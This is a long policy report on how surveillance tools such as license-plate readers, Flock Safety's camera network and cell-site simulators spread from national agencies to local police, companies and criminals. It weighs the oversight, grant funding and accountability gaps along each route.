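# How Capabilities Built for National Agencies Reach Less Accountable Users

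## Who uses these tools and who checks them

Many surveillance capabilities that national police, border and intelligence agencies built or used first have since reached town police departments, companies, private individuals and criminals. A capability is something a user can do with a tool, such as finding out where a car has been or reading a phone from a distance. Capabilities usually spread to smaller customers with less money, although some tools started with private buyers and later reached national agencies. The common worry is that the new users face fewer checks than the old ones did.

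Four technologies account for much of this history. A license-plate reader is a camera that records the plate, place and time of each passing vehicle, so anyone with the stored records can reconstruct a car's movements weeks later. A data fusion platform, such as Palantir's well-known Gotham, joins separate databases, such as arrest records and vehicle registrations, so that one search returns everything they hold on a person, car or address. A facial recognition search compares one face with a large stored collection to suggest who it is. This is much harder than the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone. Spyware is software that someone secretly places on a phone or computer to read its contents or listen through it. Governments have used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, for this purpose.

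### The users

National agencies do two kinds of work under different laws. Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) collect information about foreign powers and seldom have to show a court what they found. National police and border agencies stop and arrest people, so their evidence can come before a judge. The FBI does both kinds of work.

Local police are far more numerous, and the tools they have depend heavily on their size. Every US police department that serves more than a million residents reports using license plate readers, compared with nearly 22 percent of all departments, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

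Private buyers include shops, banks, landlords, homeowners' associations and people who want to watch a spouse. Criminals also use these tools, and some of them belong to the other groups. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate readers, cites two Kansas police officers who were authorized to use such cameras and used them to stalk their ex-partners.

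### Five questions about accountability

How accountable a user is depends on what legal authority the user needs, who approves a use, whether the system logs each use, whether an outsider can inspect the log, and what a wronged person can do.

In the United States, legal checks on police use of these tools start with the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. Police conduct a search when they intrude on private property to get information, or when they intrude on something a person keeps private and society accepts as reasonably private. If there is no search, they need no warrant. A warrant is a judge's or magistrate's permission for a search. To get one, officers must show probable cause, a fair basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime, and must describe exactly what they will search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S.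 Supreme Court considered whether obtaining phone location records from a company is a search. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to produce data on phones within 150 meters of the building around that time. Google sent anonymous records for 19 users, then longer tracks for nine, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that this was not a search because Chatrie had let Google collect the data. The Court held that it was a search because people reasonably expect records of their phone's location to stay private, even when the records cover only a couple of hours and a company holds them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers plate readers. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports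 opposite rulings from federal judges in Oklahoma and Alabama.

The usual American answers to the five questions look like this.

| User | Legal authority needed | Who approves a use | Is each use logged? | Can an outsider inspect the log? | What a wronged person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Foreign intelligence law at home; a presidential order for most spying abroad | A secret court at home; the executive branch abroad | Yes, for searches for Americans in certain databases | The secret court, committees of Congress and a privacy board, all behind closed doors | Very little, unless prosecutors use the material in court |
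| National police or border agency | A warrant for phone location; no specific federal law on plate readers | A judge for a warrant; otherwise the agency itself | Under the agency's own rules | Congress and inspectors general | Ask a court to exclude the evidence; few routes to damages |
| City police department | A warrant for phone location; state laws on plate readers vary | A judge for a warrant; often the officer alone for a plate search | Often, in the supplier's software | The council, and in some states anyone who files a records request | Ask a court to exclude the evidence; sue the officer or the city |
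| Company | Usually none, beyond contracts and privacy statutes | Its own managers | If the company chooses | Rarely, when a court or regulator demands it | Sue, where a statute or contract allows it |
| Criminal | None; the use is often a crime in itself | Nobody | No | Only if police seize the equipment | Report it and hope that police find the culprit |

For the intelligence agency, who uses these tools and who checks them depends mostly on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To target an individual, the government must persuade a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. This is different from showing that the target has committed a crime, and the court hears only the government's side. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each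 person, under procedures that the court reviewed at least once a year. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, but surveillance under it continues because the court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, which remains valid after the statute's expiry. *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights campaign group, described a push in November to renew the power through a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

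Plate readers are less tightly regulated. The Congressional Research Service finds no federal statute specific to police use of them, only general rules on investigations and a mix of state laws. Connecticut added a law this year. *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026) summarizes it as setting conditions on public agencies' use of the systems and their data. Elsewhere, the main limit may be a police department's own manual. The Institute for Justice objects that Norfolk's procedures limit searches to "law enforcement purposes" without defining the phrase, which in practice leaves each officer to decide what it means.

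People wronged by local police have better legal remedies than people wronged by federal officers. A federal civil rights statute from 1871 lets people sue state and local officials who violate the Constitution. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officers, and the courts have allowed such suits against them only in narrow circumstances.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, not companies. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise location to tell them about nearby stores and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the data. Police would now normally need a valid warrant to get the same records.

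The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets common minimum rules for logging and inspecting police use of personal data. American plate-reader searches have no such common rules. Under the directive, member states must make police systems log each time an officer consults or discloses personal data, including the time, the justification and, as far as possible, the officer's identity. An independent data protection authority can demand those logs, and people who think police mishandled their data can complain to the authority and go to court. The directive does not require a judge to approve each search, and it does not cover national security, so intelligence services are governed by their own countries' laws.

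### Where the ordering fails

The table lists users roughly from most to least accountable. The order is fairly reliable for companies and criminals, but less reliable for government users, because a rule does little good when no outsider can see whether the agency follows it. For example, former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had for years tried to keep its plate-reader program out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where the cameras were, according to a passage quoted by the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group. This kind of secrecy prevents defendants from challenging searches that prosecutors never mention.

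Towns' surveillance contracts are far less secret than the NSA's work, and local councils can vote to end them, a check that residents don't have on the NSA. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reports that the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8-0 in August to stop using plate readers after weeks of study and public comment.

National agencies, unlike towns, have watchdogs with security clearances. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, has played a large part in exposing misuse of Section 702. The FBI has admitted to improperly searching Section 702 data for people involved in the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. The government also publishes counts of FBI searches for Americans' information, which fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413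 in 2025. No federal law requires town police departments to report a comparable count of their license plate searches.

But the board has had only one member since last year, though it has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports. In April its staff published a report warning that too few searches for Americans' data could let threats go unnoticed. Critics dismissed it as the work of a single member. Whatever the report's merits, the intelligence agency's answer to the fourth question is much weaker in 2026 than the statute suggests.

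A council can cancel a tool that it knows about and pays for, but police can also get money elsewhere. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, argues that federal grants can cut elected officials out of the decision, leaving police with powerful equipment and no locally set rules for using it. Police can also spend assets seized from suspects. EFF, citing a Justice Department review, reports that police in Calexico, California, spent roughly $100,000 in seized assets on surveillance gear and used it to look for damaging material on residents who had filed complaints and on members of the city council, which was supposed to oversee them. Town police are therefore easier to stop than a national agency only where the council knows what equipment they have and controls the budget.

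### Owning, buying access and receiving results

A user can own a tool, buy access to somebody else's, or receive its results. The Border Patrol's license plate reader program involves all three. The agency ran its own readers, some hidden in ordinary traffic equipment, and had access to plate data from other police agencies and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). An algorithm flags cars whose routes look suspicious, and federal agents may pass the tip to local police, according to CBS News' *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. Local officers can therefore act on the results without owning a reader or having access to the data.

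Users who own a tool are more independent than those who rely on access to it or on its results, which they can lose through someone else's decision. This weakness is known as supplier dependence. Google received its first warrant like the one in *Chatrie* in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and it was the only company known to respond to them. Police lost this method in July 2025, a year before the Supreme Court ruled on it, when Google moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data.

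Rules for owners of surveillance equipment may also fail to cover users who only have access to it. EFF reports that in San Francisco a wealthy donor paid for camera networks run by neighborhood business districts, and that police then had live access to them for more than a week during Black Lives Matter protests. Police can also get access to doorbell cameras and homeowners' associations' plate readers. EFF objects that such arrangements let police avoid the transparency rules that apply to equipment the government owns.

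### Five channels

A channel is a way for a capability to pass from one kind of user to another. Five channels recur, and the same tool may spread through more than one.

1. A national agency pays for a smaller force's equipment or lends its own. One federal program alone, the State Homeland Security Program, awarded $9.9 billion between 2003 and 2014 for planning, training and equipment of all kinds, by Crump's count.
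2. A small customer takes out a cheap subscription and joins a network, which gives it the records that other subscribers collect as well as its own.
3. The maker of a tool, or people who used to work there, adapt it for customers with smaller budgets and less demanding rules.
4. Somebody with no link to the original agency rebuilds the capability from published research and publicly available data.
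5. A customer or broker resells the tool, or a thief takes it. Data leaks the same way: in 2019 hackers broke into a plate-reader supplier, and 50,000 of the border agency's plate scans ended up on the web, according to EFF.

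## Federal grants and lent equipment: how local police got national tools

Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress has offered local police large amounts of money to buy surveillance equipment. It cannot order them to buy it, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution forbids Congress to command state and local officials. Federal agencies have also lent their own equipment to local police.

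### How a grant becomes a purchase

The Urban Areas Security Initiative, which funds large, densely populated areas that the Department of Homeland Security considers likely terrorist targets, awarded $8.4 billion between 2003 and 2014, by Crump's count. Operation Stonegarden, which pays state and local police to help with border security, awarded $361 million between 2008 and 2014. Both sums cover much besides surveillance, and nobody knows how much went to it. Homeland Security did not require Urban Areas recipients to itemize their purchases, so in 2012 Senator Tom Coburn's staff had to ask police departments one at a time, according to Privacy SOS's *On surveillance tech grants for police*, a post by the ACLU of Massachusetts. In California, federal money funded roughly 40 percent of the surveillance programs whose funding the ACLU of California (2015) could trace.

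In 2008 Seattle won a share of a federal Urban Areas grant, and its council passed an ordinance letting the police chief accept about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The ordinance did not mention a drone, but in 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the money on a small one.

Federal agencies shape these purchases before any city council sees them. Homeland Security publishes a list of equipment that its grants can buy, which has included devices for monitoring phone calls and extracting data from phones. Applicants write proposals to suit the program's priorities. Oakland's staff seem to have proposed a citywide surveillance center because the administrators of a port security grant wanted projects that connected a whole region. The staff told the city council about the application three days before the deadline. When a council does vote, it is usually on whether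 to accept the money. Crump found nothing in the statutes and regulations behind the grants she studied that required elected officials to take part. In Bellingham, Washington, police used a $21,200 Justice Department grant to buy software that predicts where crime will happen, and did not need to ask the council, according to The Nation's *American Military Technology Has Come Home*.

Once the grant runs out, the city has to maintain the equipment. After budget cuts, Seattle could afford to maintain an earlier set of surveillance cameras in only one of its parks. A department may also turn to federal money again, as the San Bernardino County sheriff's office in California did in 2019 when the maker of its phone-tracking device was about to stop supporting it.

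### Seattle, Oakland and San Diego

Seattle's council members learned about the drone from the press in 2012, after EFF sued the Federal Aviation Administration for its records of drone flights. The aircraft weighed about two pounds, stayed up for ten minutes and made too much noise to watch anyone unnoticed. Crump doubts that it was much of a threat to civil liberties or much use to the police. But the way police acquired it angered residents, and the mayor ended the program in 2013.

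By then a second grant was causing more serious trouble. In 2012 the council had unanimously let the police accept nearly $5 million in port security money for a wireless network with 30 cameras, which the department said would watch port facilities and the shoreline. The department also put cameras in parts of downtown where people lived, and reporters later found that the network could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. The city shelved the network. The council also passed the first ordinance in the country requiring city departments to get its approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. More than two years later the police had not asked the council to approve any purchases. Crump could not tell whether the ordinance had deterred them or they were relying on its exception for temporary use in criminal investigations.

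In Oakland, city staff disclosed their plans. In July 2010 they asked a council committee to accept $2.9 million for the surveillance center, which would bring the port's and the city's cameras and sensors into one system. The committee agreed in under two minutes without asking a question, and the full council approved it in a single vote along with 64 other items. When staff asked for up to $2 million more in 2013, the press had just begun publishing Edward Snowden's documents on NSA surveillance, and residents came to object. By March 2014, 149 people had asked to speak at one meeting. A closely divided council confined the center to the port and had a group of residents draft its privacy policy. That group led to a permanent privacy commission, which was still meeting every month in 2019 (CityLab, 2019).

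San Diego's facial recognition tool came from a regional planning body that few residents had heard of. The body's police data-sharing arm won a $418,000 Justice Department grant in 2007 and built a search that officers could run from a tablet. Officers seem to have started using it in 2011, and EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed it to the public in 2013. Members of the planning body's board said they had been only dimly aware of it. Law enforcement officials held nine of the fifteen votes on the committee that oversaw the program. A review proposed giving elected officials a majority, but the board chose an even split. In 2015 the board also adopted rules that limited when officers could run a search and required them to delete the photos within 24 hours. By then the system had about 800 registered users in 28 agencies.

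In all three places, police or city staff chose the tool, and federal officials influenced the choice by deciding what to fund. Neither group wrote rules for its use until there was a public controversy. The grants' stated purpose mattered little once the equipment arrived. Seattle's money was for fighting terrorism, but the argument there was entirely about everyday policing. Oakland is the strongest evidence of the three that a council vote is not enough, because its council had the information but did not understand what it meant.

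Three cases cannot show how common this is. Crump chose these cities because journalists or campaigners had already exposed what happened there, and she says the cases cannot support conclusions about cause. A city that debated a grant properly and then accepted it would probably have made no headlines. The cases also do not isolate the effect of federal money. In 2008, when Seattle's council barred the use of certain funds for park cameras, the police found the money elsewhere.

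### Free trials and gifts

Suppliers and donors can also provide police with equipment before a council has a chance to vote. In many places a free trial does not need the approval that a paid contract would, according to EFF's *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* (2026). Denver's police have been testing drones from two competing suppliers, Flock Safety and Skydio, but have not yet bought any. EFF adds that some companies keep a tool running after a city has declined to fund it or has run out of money. Nott makes a similar complaint about plate reader trials in *The “Free Trial” Police State*, adding that they often avoid the security checks that come with a normal purchase.

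Gifts work in much the same way. They come from private police foundations, other police departments, and donors such as the one in San Francisco who paid for business districts' camera networks. In 2014, Seattle donated its unwanted drone to Los Angeles, where public opposition was so strong that the police never flew it. Seattle's ordinance should cover such gifts because it applies to acquiring equipment, not just paying for it.

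### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator is a radio device that imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and send it the unique number on their SIM card. Police use it either to find a phone they are already looking for or to list every phone in an area, as Mayer (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer*. Both uses also pick up bystanders' phones. Simulators exploit a weakness in second-generation (2G) networks, which date from the 1990s and never required a mast to prove that it was genuine. A simulator can push newer phones back onto 2G.

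The best-known model is the Stingray, made by the defense contractor Harris Corporation. Such devices were originally only for military and national security use, according to Gizmodo. The FBI has used them, and lent them to local police, since at least 1995, according to AFSC's *L3Harris Technologies Inc*, a company profile by a Quaker campaign group. Local police began to own them about a decade later. Homeland Security was awarding grants for the devices by 2006, the year police in Charlotte, North Carolina, bought their first, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology. By 2018, federal agencies owned more than 400 simulators and at least 73 state and local agencies had their own, by Mayer's count.

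Homeland Security grants paid for only some of these devices. According to EFF, a congressional inquiry found that the grants had contributed a little over $1.8 million to local purchases. At the prices the inquiry gave, $41,500 to $500,000 each, that would have bought about 43 of the cheapest devices or three of the most expensive. Police also used other money, including assets seized from suspects and, in North Carolina, revenue from a state tax on illegal drugs.

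The FBI's control over sales mattered more than the grants. The Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before it is sold, let makers sell cell-site simulators only to law enforcement agencies that signed a secrecy agreement with the FBI. Letters published by Katz-Lacabe, a privacy researcher, show that Harris told the FBI which department wanted to buy, the FBI completed an agreement with that department, and Harris could then sell it a "state-and-local version" with restricted software. Katz-Lacabe told Gizmodo that this version could only track phones, while the federal one could also intercept calls and texts.

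The agreements required police to drop a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. One from Oklahoma told officers to find independent evidence for whatever the simulator had turned up, which let them keep the device out of court. The Nation describes a Baltimore robbery trial in which a detective would not explain how police had traced a phone. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," the judge replied, threatening to hold the detective in contempt. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence. *The Further Democratization of Stingray* (Schneier, 2015) reports that police in St. Louis dropped a case rather than discuss the technology. In Sarasota, Florida, US marshals seized records that the local police were about to give the ACLU. Judges often did not know about the simulators either. Sacramento police admitted using them in more than 500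 investigations without telling judges or prosecutors.

Press reports, lawsuits and a congressional inquiry gradually made the use of cell-site simulators public. Since 1997, the Justice Department's guidance had been that neither the Constitution nor any statute required a warrant to use one. In September 2015 the department adopted a policy of getting a warrant first, and Homeland Security followed in October. The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) credits the committee's own investigation for the change. The new policies also required agents to tell the judge that they planned to use a simulator. But these were internal rules that a later administration could drop, and they did not bind local police.

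At the end of 2016 most states had no statute requiring a warrant, and many local forces relied on a much weaker court order, which required an officer only to certify that the information was relevant to an investigation. But by 2018 every recent ruling that Mayer knew of, including appeals decisions in Maryland and Washington, D.C., had treated the use of a simulator as a search that normally needs a warrant. The Supreme Court had not settled the point. Its 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, on phone companies' location records, expressly left live tracking undecided, and *Chatrie* also concerned records held by a company.

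Mayer reads federal law as already barring local police from using cell-site simulators at all. The devices transmit on frequencies that phone companies hold under exclusive licenses, and the exemption for federal agencies does not cover cities. The Justice Department had not prosecuted anyone for operating one, so the ban had no practical effect.

Gizmodo reported in October 2020 that Harris, by then called L3Harris, had told local police agencies the previous year that it would stop selling to them and stop providing software updates and spare parts. The company did not comment, but police records from Miami-Dade and three places in California describe the same withdrawal, and Miami-Dade's records date it to June 2020. Ventura County expected its device to become completely obsolete.

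Police replaced the devices quickly. At least six agencies turned to the Nyxcell, a simulator made by the Canadian firm Octasic and sold through a company in North Carolina. New York's state police had bought a simulator from that company as early as 2018. In June 2020, Anaheim's council voted 6–0 to approve a $755,000 purchase, with one member abstaining to learn more about how police had used the old simulator (Center for Human Rights and Privacy, 2020). San Bernardino's sheriff's office, which used its simulator about 300 times a year, planned to buy a new one for roughly $636,500, paid for with seized assets and a federal drug-enforcement grant.

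The secrecy agreements hid the spread of simulators but did not slow it, and they probably helped it by sparing police a public debate. If Katz-Lacabe is right about the software, the FBI's control over sales did restrict what local police received. Warrant rules changed how police used the devices but did not stop them from buying more. Price probably limited the spread most, since 73 agencies is a tiny share of the roughly 18,000 in the United States. Harris's withdrawal could have ended local use within a few years if no other company had been selling simulators.

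People outside government could also get cell-site simulators. EFF estimated after the 2016 report that building one cost about $1,500, and Mayer found illegal ones readily available on the black market. Pell and Soghoian had already argued in *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* that the government was losing its monopoly on the technology and that Congress should address the weaknesses in the phone network. Fixing those weaknesses would stop criminals and foreign spies from using simulators, but it would also stop the police from using them.

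### Surplus military equipment

Since 1997 the Defense Department has transferred surplus equipment to police under the 1033 Program. In December 2014 local police held 44,275 pairs of the department's night-vision goggles, along with the armored vehicles and rifles that get most of the attention. Researchers have studied this program more closely than any of the surveillance grants, partly because the government later took some of the equipment back.

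Two 2017 papers concluded that the equipment reduced crime, and the Justice Department cited them that year when the Trump administration lifted Obama-era limits. Both papers used data that combined all the police departments in a county. Mummolo's *Re-evaluating police militarization* explains that this can mislead. If crime falls in a city while its suburbs receive the equipment, a county-level analysis will attribute the city's fall in crime to the suburbs' equipment. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (Gunderson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis for individual departments with more detailed records and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

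In 2015 the Obama administration ordered several hundred police departments to return certain weapons and vehicles, while other departments kept theirs for reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande compared the two groups and found essentially no difference in violent crime or officer safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). This evidence is stronger than that from earlier studies because it does not depend on working out who held what over many years, which is hard to do. When Lowande checked 3.8 million inventory records, he found that more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from police inventories in a typical three months. The same problem undermines the evidence that the equipment makes police more violent.

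The recall shows that the federal government can get equipment back when it keeps track of who has it, and that police lost little measurable benefit when it did. It is much weaker evidence about surveillance tools, which may well help solve crimes even if armored vehicles do not. Tom Clark, a political scientist at Emory who discussed the Gunderson study for Emory University (2020), argued that programs like this should come with money and rules for reporting, so that analysts can find out whether they work. Coburn's staff had found a similar problem in the Urban Areas grants. One California region had spent $6.2 million on license plate readers and could not explain how the readers had helped against terrorism, although they had found stolen cars.

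## License-plate readers: from border crossings to homeowners' associations

The British government invented license plate readers, and federal and state grants later helped put them in American patrol cars. They spread much further once a company began renting them to homeowners' associations and small towns. Federal agencies now also receive records from the towns' readers.

### How a reader works

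A license-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, often with infrared light so that it works in the dark. Software finds the plate in the picture and saves its characters as text. One record can contain the plate number and state, the picture, the camera's identity and coordinates, and the date and time, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the CBP License Plate Reader Technology* (2020), which covers the border agency's readers. The picture sometimes also shows the driver and passengers.

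The software then compares the number with a hot list of plates that police are looking for. The FBI compiles a national one, which includes stolen cars and plates linked to wanted people, and refreshes it twice a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). If the number matches, an officer gets an alert almost at once but still has to check that the entry is correct and up to date before making an arrest.

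Hardly any passing cars are on a hot list, so even a few misread plates that match it can make up a large share of the alerts. In a randomized trial in Vallejo, California, 37 percent of alerts from fixed readers and 35 percent from readers on vehicles were misreads, according to the Brennan Center's policy paper *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020).

An alert can only find a car that police already want. Stored records are more powerful because they also include cars that nobody suspected at the time. They show where a car has been and which cars passed a certain place on a certain night. With enough cameras, software can also work out a car's route without access to its GPS. Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* gives the example of a car that passes a highway camera at 1:04 p.m., one on a gravel road at 1:23 and a third on another rural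 road minutes later.

Most stored records are about people police do not suspect of anything. Los Angeles police alone had collected more than 320 million scans by 2020, according to the Brennan Center. That year the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that four readers on two bridges did not invade a suspect's privacy, but added that enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search.

### From a police laboratory to American patrol cars

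The Police Scientific Development Branch, a research unit of Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, invented the plate reader in 1976. It had working prototypes by 1979 and tested them at the Dartford Tunnel, east of London, to find stolen vehicles. Geoffrey Hill, an engineer who worked on the early commercial versions, tells this history in Traffic Technology Today. EMI Electronics won the first industrial contract, but Computer Recognition Systems, a small firm that mainly made cameras for checking products on factory lines, did most of the later commercial work.

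Much of that work was for road engineers. In one survey, about 50 cameras on motorway bridges taped the morning traffic, and software matched the plates to show where each vehicle had joined and left. In 1993 the firm and its partners put readers at roadworks on the M20 in Kent, along with a sign that displayed the plate number and speed of anyone driving too fast. After two weeks the share of drivers exceeding the 50 mph limit had fallen from 36.3 percent to 17 percent, but police could not yet prosecute anyone on this evidence.

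Police used plate readers again, on a larger scale, in the City of London, the capital's financial district. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the district in 1992 and 1993, the City's police set up a ring of checkpoints and cameras in response, and they added plate readers in 1997.

The US Border Patrol began using license-plate readers in the late 1990s, and American police departments followed in the 2000s. In 2007 about 400 of the country's 18,000 police agencies had at least one, according to Government Fleet's *License Plate Scanners Help Recover Stolen Cars, But Raise Concerns* (2007). A device cost about $20,000 and consisted of two to four cameras on the roof or bumper of a patrol car and a computer in the trunk. It let an officer check about 75 times as many plates in a shift as calling them in to a dispatcher. Police in Springdale, Ohio, had one for their 13 cars.

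About a decade after the Border Patrol started using license-plate readers, only one local agency in 45 had adopted them. Federal agencies were spending far more than local ones. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set up its own network of readers in 2008, according to the ACLU of Maine. In October 2010 the border agency awarded a contract worth up to $350 million for more readers, according to *License plate readers help police and Border Patrol, but worry privacy advocates* (Dissent, 2010), a privacy blogger's repost of a news story.

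Local adoption then sped up, mostly in larger places. By 2013 about one in six local police departments used readers, including most of those serving 25,000 or more people, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015). Cynthia Lum and colleagues surveyed agencies with at least 100 officers for *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* (2019) and found that at least two-thirds had readers, more than three times as many as ten years earlier, but averaged only about eight each. In the 2020 federal survey, nearly 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies had readers, but still only about 22 percent of all local police departments did.

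Grants help explain why large agencies led. Federal and state money paid for most of the early spread, according to RAND's *License Plate Readers Are an Important Police Tool* (2014) and the study it summarizes, and big departments have staff who can apply for it. The price of police equipment had barely moved by 2020, when a new device still cost $15,000 to $20,000, according to estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites. But software that read plates from an existing security camera could cost as little as $50 per camera.

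### Repossession firms and their databases

Meanwhile, companies were also collecting plate records. Lenders hire repossession firms to find the cars of people who have stopped paying, and firms that use plate readers for this record every other car they pass. Data companies combine these records with others from parking garages, toll booths and police, and sell access to the combined database. One of the largest, Vigilant Solutions, owned by Motorola Solutions, had more than 5 billion scans by 2020, according to the Brennan Center. Police had provided 1.5 billion of them, so departments were paying for a database that other departments had helped to fill.

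Private customers use these records too. Lenders check whether loan applicants live where they say they do, and insurers look for signs that a customer uses a car for business.

The border agency became a customer for commercial license-plate data in 2020. By its own account, it had until then used only readers that it owned or operated. DHS promised that agents would search the commercial data only for people they had already identified, that the system would delete results within 24 hours unless an agent saved them, and that nobody would use the data to look for new patterns. It also admitted that a driver could opt out only by avoiding the monitored area, which it called "generally unrealistic." The border agency could now search records from anywhere in the country without installing cameras, and much of that data came from businesses with no role in law enforcement.

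### Flock Safety

Flock Safety started with neighborhoods. Garrett Langley, an engineer in Atlanta, founded it in 2017 with two former colleagues after a series of break-ins in his area. His first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box. Four years later, homeowners' associations still made up more than 40 percent of the business, according to the Fortune article *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). Police contracts became the larger part of the business only after that.

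The company made readers easier to buy and install. Its cameras run on solar power and send pictures over cellular networks, so they can go almost anywhere. They cost around $3,000 each per year under public contracts, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Over seven years, a town pays slightly more for one camera than the $20,000 a device cost in 2007, but it doesn't have to pay the full price at once, which often required a grant.

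By August 2026 Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, and they recorded 20 billion scans a month. In 2016 and 2017, 173 police agencies scanned a total of 2.5 billion plates. Flock's cameras now record that many scans in less than four days. The company's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, and investors valued it at $8.3 billion.

In early December 2026, Flock said it would cut 28 percent of its staff after what it called its "most challenging" year, according to news reports relayed by the campaign site DeFlock The USA in *Surveillance Daily* (2026). Dozens of cities had cancelled contracts by then.

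License-plate reader technology spread downwards from national agencies over about forty years, but surveillance tools can also spread upwards. Flock started with homeowners' associations, then expanded to town police and eventually to federal agencies.

### One search across thousands of towns

In 2014 RAND found that police departments often had no way to share plate records with neighboring departments. On Flock's system, a department can use a setting to open its cameras to other agencies, across its state or nationwide, and search theirs in return. Each new member therefore makes a subscription more useful to the others. Officers can search by plate number or by a description of the vehicle, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers.

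This gives a small department far more reach than it could pay for. In May 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of having had an abortion, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a running list of cases in which automated license plate readers (ALPRs) were misused. The Institute says the deputy was acting at the request of the woman's abusive partner. A few years earlier, a typical large police agency had about eight readers of its own to search.

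The search also shows how the network can extend one state's law into others. Texas bans nearly all abortions, but many of the cameras stood in states where abortion is legal. Officers in Wisconsin justified searching a man's car for marijuana partly by citing his frequent trips to Michigan, where the drug is legal. A town that votes to install cameras to catch burglars may not realize it is helping with investigations like these.

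Local governments do not always know who can access the data or who owns the cameras. In August 2026 the authorities in Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered their Flock cameras after a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the data. In St. Lucie County, Florida, officials could not work out who owned several local Flock cameras.

Homeowners' associations can search their own cameras and choose to share the records with police, but the nationwide search is for law enforcement. That search, the most powerful version of the tool, has reached small police departments but not private customers.

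### Records that flow up to federal agencies

Federal agencies reach local cameras by paying for them, by buying or borrowing access, and by asking local officers to search for them.

The Border Patrol pays for some license-plate readers through Operation Stonegarden grants and connects them to its own computers, according to the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). In 2021 the sheriff of Ward County, Texas, applied for a grant to buy a covert mobile reader that would send its data to a Border Patrol intelligence unit. Congress has allocated $450 million to Stonegarden for the next four fiscal years, up from $342 million over the previous four. The Border Patrol can also use the DEA's network, which includes readers owned by state, local and tribal police.

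Flock gave federal agencies access to its readers in 2025 without telling most of its customers. Langley had denied that the company had federal contracts, according to Michigan Public (2026). In August 2025, after a Denver television station reported otherwise, he admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that Flock had run pilot programs with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations, another arm of the Department of Homeland Security. He wrote that the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, and that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. Tau and Burke counted at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states to which the Border Patrol had access for a time.

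An audit in Illinois found that the border agency had accessed the state's data, according to the Associated Press' *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*. Illinois bans sharing plate data with federal immigration authorities. Flock paused the pilots, put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and nationwide searches.

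These changes may not matter much, because a federal agent can ask a local officer to run the search instead. Some counties in California and Illinois had reported looking up plates for the border agency, which both states forbid. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras* describes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) getting Flock data through local police in the same way. Such a search looks to Flock like any other local search unless the officer records the real reason.

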